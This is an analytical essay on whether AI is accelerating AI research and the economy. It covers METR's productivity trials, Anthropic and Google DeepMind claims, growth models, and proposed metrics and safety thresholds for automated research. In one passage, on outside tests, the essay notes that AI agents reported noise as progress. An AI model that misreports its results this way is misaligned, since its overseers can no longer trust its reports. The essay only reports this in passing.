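People are bad at estimating how much AI helps them, as METR showed in a 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") describes the method. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks on large software projects they had contributed to for years. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Most used the coding tool Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

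The programmers expected AI to speed them up by 24 percent. They took 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use it, but afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The AI tools they used are long obsolete, so the slowdown isn't evidence of how AI affects programmers now. Their misjudgment of their own speed is still relevant, because they made it even though they had just done the work and recorded their screens.

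One of METR's researchers told IBM that the trial could not explain the mistake. Quentin Anthony, a participant, suggested that people treat AI as a button that might solve the whole problem at once, and find pressing it again more fun than working through the problem. Time spent waiting for AI may also feel less like work.

Errors of this size can't account for the gap between 12 and 2. If a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the programmers took 119 minutes with it and believed they had taken about 80, so they were wrong by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing 12 by 1.5 still leaves 8. Anthropic's staff could be making a larger mistake, since few of them can remember how long their present work would take without AI. But most of the gap probably comes from work that AI doesn't speed up and the limited supply of chips.

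METR ran a second trial with newer tools and found that its method was becoming less reliable. METR (2026) reported in February that programmers were leaving out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. Suppose AI saves 10 percent of the time on six of a programmer's tasks and 70 percent on the other four. The average saving is 34 percent, but if she submits only the first six, the trial will show a saving of 10 percent. The most enthusiastic users may also refuse to take part, and METR probably made this more likely by lowering the pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound on AI's true effect on these programmers.

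Surveys can exaggerate the benefit of AI and randomised trials can understate it, so companies have no easy way to measure how much their research depends on AI. They could have teams work without it for a month, but they would lose a lot of progress, and the teams would be out of practice at working that way.

METR had objected to Anthropic's use of surveys well before the twelvefold figure appeared. In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the evidence in the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support the conclusion. According to the review, Anthropic's case depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. With a random sample of that size, a result of 50 percent on a yes-or-no question has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. METR also criticised the questions for being coarse and for how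 Anthropic had framed them.

METR also faulted Anthropic for overlooking how much AI might accelerate research before fully automating it. A larger survey would not have fixed this, because every employee could truthfully answer that a model couldn't replace a researcher even if it helped them all work twice as fast. METR's assessment in November found a substantial acceleration at a company whose researchers were still very much involved.

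### Google DeepMind's two answers

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI was not significantly speeding up its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal capabilities index kept rising at a steady rate. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

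On November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, seemed to say the opposite in an interview, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International reported the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements can be true if AI's contribution grew between them, or if he was thinking of models that came out after the October report. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster, by dividing the same progress among more releases. His remark is weaker evidence than the October report, because he gave no number and the report was based on an internal measurement. A company's leaders may also use "self-improvement" for any AI help with building the next model, and Google DeepMind already had plenty of that help in October.

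AI writes a great deal of the code at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, while Google DeepMind found no significant change in its own. Anthropic may use AI more effectively or have had more work that AI could speed up. The difference could also come from the measurements, because the two companies use different indexes and METR's estimate for Anthropic depends on which earlier period is used for comparison and which models are included. Nobody outside Google DeepMind has examined it as closely. These results suggest that writing most of the code with AI does not guarantee a measurable acceleration.

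### Short of parity

Under Cotra's removal test, AI research reaches parity when losing the AI would hurt progress more than losing all the people. METR's figures allow a rough estimate of the loss from removing the AI. If Anthropic's pace would fall from 2 to 1.2 without AI's recent contribution, the loss is 40 percent. At the top of METR's range, the pace would fall from 3 to 1.4, a 53 percent loss. Anthropic's research would therefore have reached parity only if AI working alone could sustain around half the present pace.

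These figures understate what Anthropic would lose by going back to the AI of 2020, the comparison Redwood Research uses, because researchers already had some help from AI in 2024 and 2025. A larger loss would make parity easier to reach. Even so, AI working alone seems well short of parity. The agents in the outside tests could do the engineering but chose poor experiments, gave up on good ideas and reported noise as progress. Anthropic's internal models are better, but METR found that they could not make the most important contributions by themselves.

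It is harder to tell whether AI research has reached adequacy, the earlier stage at which AI could make at least some progress without people. Sol's work on Luna suggests that AI could improve models for a while by applying known methods. Cotra was unsure in early 2026 whether a population of agents would get stuck within weeks, and neither outside test ran long enough to find out. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had only six days, and they largely stopped looking for new approaches after the first day. The best guess is that AI has reached or nearly reached adequacy in research where it can easily check the results, but not in open-ended research.

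OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, The Indian Express reports. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that AI will take over the remaining tasks about as quickly as the earlier ones. That is doubtful, because the earlier tasks included most of the coding, while the remaining ones include choosing experiments, where nobody finds out what the rejected experiments would have shown.

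## Whether either kind of automation would transform the economy

Economists disagree about whether automating ordinary work or automating AI research would do more for the economy, and about whether either would be enough to transform it as the industrial revolution did.

### What research has contributed to growth

The heads of AI companies tend to expect AI's largest effects to come through research. OpenAI's Sam Altman, for example, thinks AI's effect on scientific progress may surpass all its other effects. In an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett call this view very likely wrong, mainly because research has contributed little to past growth.

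From 1988 to 2022, American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9 percent a year. Total factor productivity, which leaves out the effect of giving workers more equipment, grew by 0.8 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only 0.2 points of that to private R&D. Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 for public R&D, which is a much smaller part of spending but seems to benefit other firms more. The share of labour productivity growth that came from R&D is then

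(0.2 + 0.2) / 1.9 ≈ 21 percent.

About half of the growth came from more capital per worker, such as machines and buildings. The rest came from sources such as better management, practice and the spread of known methods. Erdil and Barnett also estimate that 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, roughly five times the effect of 1 percent more R&D. They accept that an AI used only for R&D could add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth, but think it would add more if people used it for everything else.

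This accounting probably understates the importance of research even in the past, because firms buy more machines partly when better technology makes them worth buying. In the standard growth model, a 1 percent rise in total factor productivity eventually raises output per worker by 1/(1 − α) percent, where α is capital owners' share of income. If α is a third, the 0.4 points from R&D become 0.6, or nearly a third of labour productivity growth. That is 50 percent higher than Erdil and Barnett's figure, but most of the growth still came from sources other than R&D.

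A more serious objection is that these shares come from a period when researchers were scarce. It takes decades to raise and train a scientist, so research effort could grow only slowly. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million artificial researchers. The world has about as many human researchers. The computing capacity of Nvidia chips in use has doubled roughly every ten months for six years, and another five years at that rate would multiply it by 64.

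AI research could produce more researchers, which past research rarely did. If it raised R&D's contribution to growth from 0.4 percentage points a year to 4, while everything else still contributed 1.5, R&D would account for 73 percent of growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also doubts that estimates from past decades will hold, since AI may make it easier to find and combine earlier discoveries. The historical shares are a reasonable guide to the effect of a small increase in research effort, but not of a hundredfold increase.

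### Automating production or research alone

Trammell and Korinek compare models in which AI automates only production, only R&D, or both. They use "transformative AI" to mean AI that makes machines close enough substitutes for workers to drive growth without them.

At present machines need people to run them, so firms can't keep expanding output just by buying more machines. If machines could do all the work in production, including making more machines, this limit would disappear. Let A be the value that a machine produces in a year as a multiple of its own cost. If the economy invests a fifth of its output and 5 percent of machines wear out each year, then

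growth = 0.2 × A − 0.05.

If machines produced output worth their own cost every year (A = 1), the economy would grow by 15 percent a year. With A = 2 it would grow by 35 percent, and if A kept rising, so would the growth rate. But the whole American capital stock, including houses and roads, currently produces only about 0.4 of its value in a year, even with people's help, and at that level growth would be just 3 percent. Fast growth therefore depends on robots being cheap relative to what they produce. Trammell and Korinek expect that they would be, or would become so, because firms would have strong reasons to improve them.

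A shortage of land and minerals would slow the growth from automation, but perhaps not by much, since natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income. Trammell and Korinek show that with a resource share of 5 percent, full automation of production would raise long-run growth from 1.5 times the rate of technological progress to 20 times. If technology improved by 0.8 percent a year, economic growth would rise from 1.2 percent a year to 16 percent.

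Automating R&D alone has a less certain effect. For the economy as a whole, Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that research effort has to grow about three times as fast as the technology it produces. Suppose AI does all the research while production still needs people, and technology improves by 9 percent. Output rises by 9 percent, which pays for 9 percent more research. That research improves technology by another 3 percent, which leads to another 1 percent, and so on. The feedback gradually fades, and the total improvement approaches 13.5 percent, one and a half times the original.

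The fading might not matter for a long time, because research effort could first increase enormously. Computers and similar equipment account for less than 2 percent of American GDP, so there is room to spend much more on them. Some fields also give better returns than the average. Chips doubled in efficiency about every 18 months, while the number of people working to improve them grew only a fifth as fast. A temporary burst of research might also last long enough to produce machines that can do all production work, after which growth would no longer depend on the returns to research. Trammell and Korinek therefore think that automating R&D would hasten a transformation but might not produce one by itself.

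### When the feedback loops are strong enough

An economy is more likely to automate some production and some research together than to finish one before starting the other. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a condition for such mixed cases. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if

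f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A) > 1.

Each f is the share of tasks that AI has taken over in one part of the economy: producing goods and services (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and all other research (A). Software research here means AI research, and hardware research means developing better chips. Each β measures how quickly research gets harder, as the percentage by which research effort must rise to improve the technology by 1 percent. β is about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for all other research. As before, α is capital's share of income.

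The terms come from tracing the effects of a 1 percent rise in AI labour, whether through more chips, better chips or better software. AI does a share f_Y of the work in production, so output rises by f_Y percent once firms have added the other equipment they need. The extra output pays for f_Y percent more chips. Software research effort rises by f_S percent, which makes the software f_S/β_S percent better, and chips become f_H/β_H percent better in the same way. Other research raises general productivity by f_A/β_A percent. Firms respond by investing more, which multiplies this gain by 1/(1 − α), and the number of chips they can buy rises by the same percentage as the multiplied gain.

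All four effects increase AI labour again. If they add up to more than 1 percent, each round is larger than the last and growth accelerates; if less, the rounds shrink. The table shows how much each part could contribute if AI took over all of it, with α set to one third.

| Part of the economy | Contribution if fully automated |
|---|---|
| Production of goods and services | 1 |
| Software research | 1/1 = 1 |
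| Hardware research | 1/0.2 = 5 |
| All other research | 1/(⅔ × 3.1) ≈ 0.48 |

If AI takes over the same share f of tasks everywhere, the sum is 7.48 × f, which exceeds 1 once f passes 13 percent. If AI automates only software and hardware research, the sum is 6 × f and the threshold is 17 percent. For hardware research alone, the threshold is 20 percent. Automating all software research alone brings the sum to exactly 1, the borderline case. Automating other research alone could never be enough.

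Most of these results depend on the low β for hardware, which reflects how much chips have improved for each additional researcher. But Trammell and Korinek point out that chip makers may have benefited from discoveries in other industries. If the true β is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the threshold for hardware research alone rises from 20 to 40 percent. The β for software matters just as much to the borderline case. Fully automated software research gives 1.25 if that β is 0.8, which makes growth explode, but only 0.8 if it is 1.25, which doesn't.

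A small amount of automation elsewhere would move software research off the borderline. Davidson and colleagues simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector. The sum is then

1 + 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.02 = 1.32,

and output in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. No real economy could do that, so the result means only that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it.

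### What this implies for the economic-value criterion

Suppose AI only just meets the economic-value criterion, and that firms actually use it for everything it does better than people. It takes over 51 percent of ordinary production and no research. The sum is 0.51, so growth does not become explosive. If AI also takes over 10 percent of hardware research, the sum is

0.51 + 0.10/0.2 = 1.01,

which is just enough. Without any hardware research, AI would need to take over slightly more than 49 percent of software research.

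An AI that outperformed people at most paid work could probably do the additional 10 percent of hardware research, since chip designers write code, run simulations and check each other's work. But with a β of 0.4 for hardware, that 10 percent would add only 0.25, for a total of 0.76, and AI would need to take over about a fifth of hardware research.

Failing this test does not rule out a transformation. Imagine that people do all the research, and that the chips and software they develop double the amount of AI labour every year. With f_Y at 0.51, output would be multiplied by

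2^0.51 ≈ 1.42

each year, assuming firms kept adding other equipment. Growth of 42 percent a year would transform any economy within a decade, though it would not be explosive in Davidson and colleagues' sense. It would slow down when people could no longer improve AI so quickly.

This figure is hard to believe because it depends on an assumption that also underlies the condition. Using the task shares as fixed weights implies that tasks can substitute for each other fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution of 1), so a thousand times as much accounting and software can make up for a shortage of nurses and builders. If it can't, the work that AI does becomes cheap and its share of the economy shrinks, as happened with work A in the earlier example. A contribution that starts at 0.51 would then fall towards zero as AI improved, unless AI kept taking over new tasks.

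The condition also depends on extra output paying for more chips and on firms using those chips. It leaves out regulation and the time needed to build factories and power plants. These delays have more effect on when growth would accelerate than on whether it would.

### The tasks left to people

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that tasks are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.3. The two Stanford economists call the scarce tasks "weak links". Suppose AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

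(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity. The table gives the result for a third and a half of the economy.

| Elasticity between tasks | Infinite productivity in a third | Infinite productivity in half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

The column for a third is close to the economic-value criterion, because workers receive about two-thirds of GDP and 51 percent of wages is therefore about 34 percent of GDP. At an elasticity of 0.3, AI that did this work instantly and for free would raise output by only about 19 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports the same figure from a later article by Jones, who assumes cognitive work is half of all inputs.

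If the 19 percent gain arrived over ten years, it would add about 1.75 percentage points to yearly productivity growth. Added to the historical 0.8 percent, that would roughly triple the usual growth rate. This just reaches the threshold for transformative AI that Brynjolfsson and colleagues proposed, but it would be a far smaller change than the industrial revolution.

"Nothing else changed" is a strong condition because it leaves the displaced office workers idle. If they all moved into the remaining work, such as nursing and building, and had the equipment for it, that work could double, and output would be about 2.4 times as high instead of 1.19 times. The move would take years, and many people would be unwilling or unable to make it, but an estimate of the long-run effect should include it.

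History gives some support to the assumption of weak links. Conversable Economist notes that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. An ordinary desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, yet growth did not speed up. This is good evidence that enormous progress in one kind of work need not change overall growth, but weaker evidence about a technology that could learn most kinds of work.

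### Why the growth forecasts differ

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas and the ideas lead to more automation. In their January 2026 draft, they found that output per person would be 4 percent higher by 2040, and 19 percent higher by 2060, than if growth had stayed at its initial rate. In March they lowered the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.3, along with their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people. The gain by 2060 fell to 13 percent, and growth reached only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the slides for a talk in May, Jones (2026) gives a gain of 15 percent by 2060. All these numbers are preliminary, but none amounts to anything near a transformation by 2060.

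In the same March draft, Jones and Tonetti also model a case in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Annual growth is then close to 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. This case starts with 4.2 percent growth in 2020, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are probably too early even if the rest of the model is right.

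Their own measure of how strongly growth feeds on itself also has a threshold of 1, above which growth becomes explosive. The measure is 0.95 for the economy that follows past patterns and about 2 for the one that follows the computer industry. Even at 2, the explosion takes about 40 years, because people still do some tasks for most of that time. An economy can therefore be well past the threshold and remain fairly ordinary for decades.

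Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's own equations support this. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by x percent a year, and there are enough machines for the rest, automation adds about

x/(1 − σ)

percentage points to growth. Each time the remaining tasks halve, the same number of people can do at least twice as much of each one. By Jones and Tonetti's estimate, machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. The share left to people thus fell from 67 to 19 percent, or about 1.7 percent a year. The table shows what faster automation would add, with the elasticity still at 0.3.

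| Time for the tasks left to people to halve | Added to yearly growth |
|---|---|
| 41 years (American economy since 1950) | 2.4 points |
| 17 years (computer industry) | 5.7 points |
| 10 years | 10 points |
| 3 years | 33 points |

So a low elasticity does not by itself guarantee slow growth. Jones and Tonetti get slow growth because they also assume that automation continues at its past pace. They estimated that pace from ChatGPT's answers about how far automation had gone in different years in each of 100 or more tasks per sector. If the true pace was half as fast, machines would have improved only about 0.1 points a year faster than people, rather than 3.6. The historical estimate is therefore shaky, and it is also uncertain whether AI will follow it.

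The same equations give a rough idea of how far beyond the criterion AI would have to go. Taking over half of the work that people now do would eventually multiply output by

2^(1/0.7) ≈ 2.7,

if people moved into the other half and had enough machines. Three halvings would multiply it by about 20, roughly the rise in living standards since the industrial revolution. AI would then do 87.5 percent of today's human work. On these assumptions, an AI that only just meets the criterion would have a very large effect, but would be well short of Karnofsky's standard for transformative AI. Jones similarly concludes that growth will speed up only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links.

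AI research could matter most by changing how fast AI takes over the remaining tasks. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti tried a case in which AI makes all research 25 percent more productive, on top of the automation already in the model. Output after 20 years was 22 percent higher than on the constant path, compared with 4 percent without the boost. That is a large effect from a modest assumption, and fully automated AI research might do far more for the parts of research that depend on software. Coey criticises the model for treating all ideas alike, since companies have strong reasons to direct research at the tasks holding them back. The model also doesn't give AI research its own feedback loop.

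Many of the tasks holding output back are physical. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably still do some work for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that AI will exceed human productivity by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The blog attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Jones to when general-purpose robots will match an ordinary worker. That seems right, although its own date assumes that AI's recent progress on computer tasks will carry over to physical ones.

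Even with such robots, growth could not immediately reach the rate in the bottom row of the table, because the economy would first have to build enough of them. Trammell and Korinek show that when automation outpaces the supply of machines, growth depends on how quickly machines can make more machines.

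## Which measurements would show that the labour that builds AI has been automated

No company publishes the share of AI research and production that AI has taken over, so economists who model growth from AI have to assume it. Companies are readiest to publish how much code AI writes. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's share prospectus, that Claude wrote over 90 percent of code contributions in September and that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

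The share of code written by AI can't show that AI has taken over research, because it would be 100 percent even in a laboratory where people chose every experiment. The volume of code is also a poor guide to the speed of progress. In Kwa's simplest model, 45 times as much code makes researchers √45 ≈ 6.7 times as productive, and with no extra chips they would make progress about 2.8 times as fast. METR's central figures imply that AI made Anthropic's progress only about 1.7 times as fast. The two comparisons use different starting dates, but much of the extra code is probably verbose or of little value.

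In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking automated AI research and its effects. Seven of them are especially useful for measuring how far the automation has gone. Each can mislead, so Chan and colleagues recommend using them together.

### Tests of what AI can do

Research evaluations test AI on a piece of research work, such as reproducing a published paper or predicting which of two ideas will do better. They can give early warning, since AI must be able to do the work before a company can rely on it. Anyone with access to a model can run them. Companies like to publish good scores, which help with marketing and recruitment, but may leave out bad ones.

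Most existing evaluations test software engineering, and few test the choice of ideas. Some use public material that the models may have seen in training. Evaluations also quickly become too easy to measure further improvement. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of all Anthropic's tests of hacking ability. A rising score shows that AI is getting closer to doing research alone, but it doesn't show how far AI still has to go.

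A randomised comparison is more informative. It gives the same research tasks to people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. If AI alone does as well as the mixed teams, the people added nothing to the result. If the mixed teams do better, people still contribute something, but what they contribute depends on how the rules divide the work. The result shows that checking is valuable if people mainly checked AI's work, but not if people and AI worked on separate parts.

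The choice of tasks can decide the outcome, because long, ambiguous problems favour teams of people and AI, while well-defined work that splits into many parts favours AI alone. Skilled participants are also expensive. An AI company may be reluctant to publish either result, because if people add a lot, its advertising for autonomous agents looks exaggerated, and if they add nothing, the public may worry about unemployment or loss of control. It would be better for an outside group to run the comparison, or at least to fix the tasks and rules in advance.

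### What researchers say and how they spend their time

Staff surveys are easy to run and repeat. A company can ask how many hours AI saves on each kind of task, or whether it could replace a newly hired junior researcher, and compare the answers from its safety teams with those from teams that make models more capable. But people can badly misjudge their own gains, as METR's trials and its work at Anthropic showed. Surveys can also miss tasks that AI has taken over completely. A researcher who handed all her debugging to AI a year ago may no longer think of it as part of her job, so she doesn't mention it. Companies have to collect the answers, but outside groups could write standard questions to make results comparable across companies.

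Software could instead record how researchers spend their time, using an AI system to sort what is on their screens into activities such as coding, designing experiments and checking AI's output. Suppose coding falls from 20 hours a week to 5, while checking rises from zero to 12. AI has evidently taken over much of the coding, and the record also shows how much human work has appeared elsewhere. These hours are the closest available measure of the human share in Amdahl's law, though people may spend more time on a task than it requires.

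Time records can change for other reasons, such as a new company priority. They also leave out ideas people have on walks, and they can't show whether an hour of checking takes more concentration than an hour of coding. Only the company can install the software, and its employees may object to being watched. Outside groups could build a version that reports totals without revealing what any one person did.

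### Staff, chips and money

If a company kept improving its models just as fast with far fewer researchers, AI would probably have replaced some of them. But growing staff numbers don't show that automation has stalled. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each person more productive. If a researcher with AI completes three projects in the time she used to spend on one, the company has more reason to hire another like her. It might keep hiring until AI could do the last essential part of the job, then stop abruptly. Staff numbers also depend on funding and strategy. Outsiders can estimate headcount from sites such as LinkedIn, but the company can more easily distinguish researchers from people who build products.

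The way AI companies divide their computing power may change earlier. They use it to train models, run experiments, serve customers and run AI agents for their own staff. If the agents' share rises relative to the customers' share, the company is probably automating more of its work, not just growing. However, more efficient models can hide the change. If agents need only a tenth as much computing power for the same task, a company can do five times as much automated work with half the computing power.

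Companies track this use closely because they must reserve chips months in advance for large training runs, but they consider the details highly sensitive. Outsiders can make rough estimates from spending. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect the figures confidentially and perhaps publish only totals for the whole industry.

Capital's share of research spending is easier to calculate:

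computing costs for research / total research spending × 100.

A company that spends $8 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 80 percent. If it spends another $8 billion on computing, the share rises to 89 percent. That rise would be a sign of automation if the extra computing ran agents that design and run experiments, but not if it went to bigger training runs while the same people did the same work. The share is therefore weak evidence of automation unless we know how the computing was used.

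Companies already have most of the figures in their accounts. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier. That total covers the whole company, so it can't be used on its own to calculate the capital share of research.

Even the correct capital share would leave out the wages of the people who make the chips. Chan and colleagues mention a broader measure, the network-adjusted capital share, which would indicate how far a process could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. Suppose a data centre spends $10 of every $100 on wages and $90 on chips, power and buildings. If its suppliers spend 40 percent of what they receive on wages, another $36 goes to labour, for a total of $46. Including wages further back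 in the supply chain, at mines and machine makers, would add more.

This would be the best of these measures for AI production, but a small wage bill does not prove that people are dispensable. If the only person who can repair a machine earns 0.1 percent of a factory's revenue, losing her could still stop the factory.

AI companies would have to supply most of this information, and they might have reasons to distort it. Chan and colleagues worry that a company could understate its automation for fear of government intervention. A company seeking investors might overstate it. California requires large AI developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but the description need not include any of these numbers. The Associated Press (2026) reported that most details about the technology and its risks have come from the companies, which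 the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. An outside group can examine internal measurements if a company lets it in, as METR did during eleven weeks at Anthropic.

### Rating every research task

Epoch AI's list of over sixty research tasks is more detailed. Its ratings from 0 to 5 mean the following:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking something up or polishing a text |
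| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly leads and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI split a task whenever it thought AI would automate the parts at very different times. It made especially fine divisions in work that depends on judgment, such as deciding whether to scale up a new training method, because people disagree most about how soon AI will be able to do this work.

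Epoch AI made the ratings itself and calls them quite subjective. Its article introducing the list gives no average or total, so the list itself is the main result so far. Epoch AI hopes others will improve the list, and suggests that companies could sort their internal AI usage logs by task or ask researchers how much AI helps with each task.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi quotes a similar figure from Nathan Calvin, whose list of criticisms includes the claim that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks. If "leads" has the same meaning as on Epoch AI's scale, a person still supervises and approves the work on all of those tasks. The percentage also doesn't show how important the remaining 74 percent are.

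An average of the ratings could hide the one task that limits progress. Suppose a laboratory has 60 tasks, of which AI does 59 by itself and barely helps with the last, choosing which experiments to run. The ratings are 59 fives and a one, with an average of 4.93. If people used to spend 5 percent of their time on that choice, and AI now does everything else 100 times as fast, Amdahl's law gives a gain of

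1 / (0.05 + 0.95/100) ≈ 17.

If AI then learns to choose experiments equally well and just as fast, the average rises by less than 0.07, to 5, but the gain rises from 17 to 100. A shortage of chips would make both gains much smaller in practice. Still, the biggest acceleration would coincide with a change in the average small enough to look like noise. Chan and colleagues give the same warning about their metrics, and mention high-level research direction as a task that could hold back all the others.

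The full list of ratings is therefore more useful than any total. Combined with time records, it could show which low-rated tasks take up most of the researchers' time. It would also help to ask how much progress the laboratory would lose if nobody did a given task.

### How companies turn measurements into thresholds

AI companies use measures of automation to decide when they need stronger precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for automated AI research that the company can meet in two ways, one of which is having models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. This resembles the removal test, but it concerns only what AI could do, and it allows the AI to cost more than the people it would replace. For example, models that cost $4 million a year for each $1 million researcher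 they could replace would meet the threshold.

Anthropic also meets the threshold if AI dramatically accelerates progress. The company must "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The new rate must also be twice the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. A substantial part of the doubling must plausibly come from automation rather than from more staff or chips. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

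In Anthropic's example of the doubling, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so effective computing power grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth. Until April, the policy described this as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, and some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) then clarified that it meant the pace of progress. Under Kwa's formula, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have to become about 3.5 times as productive, rather than twice, to double that pace.

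Acceleration can therefore trigger the threshold while people still do essential parts of the research, as they did at Anthropic when METR examined it.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of what Anthropic told investors. On October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it admitted that this had occurred before and said it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are consistent because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about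 where the company's research was heading.

Observation alone could hardly have settled whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold of 2, because that value lay well inside METR's confidence interval for the acceleration in benchmark scores. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed it by July 15, but most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. According to thezvi, Cotra wrote in November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

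A company that relies on forecasts can act before the evidence is complete. A benchmark shows faster progress only after researchers have built the better models, which may be too late for precautions that take months to prepare. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic has not said which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. According to METR, Anthropic's forecasts for future models were among the material the company redacted.

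OpenAI's threshold is based on researchers' productivity. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, quoted by Chan and colleagues, a model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. If such an assistant doubled each researcher's output, Kwa's formula implies that progress would be only about 1.5 times as fast, so a company could reach OpenAI's threshold well before Anthropic's. OpenAI could test whether a model meets its threshold fairly directly, by giving some researchers a human assistant and others the model, whereas Anthropic has to estimate how fast its models would have improved without AI.

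### Which measurement fits which claim

Neither company's measure of acceleration or productivity shows that AI has taken over research, and neither covers AI production. The table lists the measurement that would support each claim.

| Claim | What would show it | What people often mistake for it | Published today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Comparison with professionals on a representative sample of paid work, weighted by wages | A high score on GDPval or another test of selected tasks | No, only tests of selected kinds of work |
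| AI has taken over AI research | Little or no loss of progress when AI works without people | The share of code AI writes, productivity surveys, or a doubled pace of progress | No, only AI's results on single projects |
| AI has taken over AI production | Factories, power plants and data centres that keep running and expanding without people, including their suppliers | A high capital share at an AI company | No |
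| AI has transformed the economy | A change in output, productivity and living standards comparable to the industrial revolution, lasting many years | AI companies' revenue, or one year of fast growth | Yes, in official statistics, but with a delay |

Rapid revenue growth can be mistaken for economic transformation even when the revenue is a tiny share of world output. Mint reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Doubling the 2026 figure to cover a full year gives only about 0.03 percent of world output.

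### Approximating the removal test

A company could take people out of part of its research as an experiment, though none would fire its whole technical staff. It might randomly assign half of a set of similar projects to AI alone and the other half to its usual teams, and give both groups the same chips. AI worked alone in the tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues, but neither test included a matching group of people who started the same projects under the same conditions.

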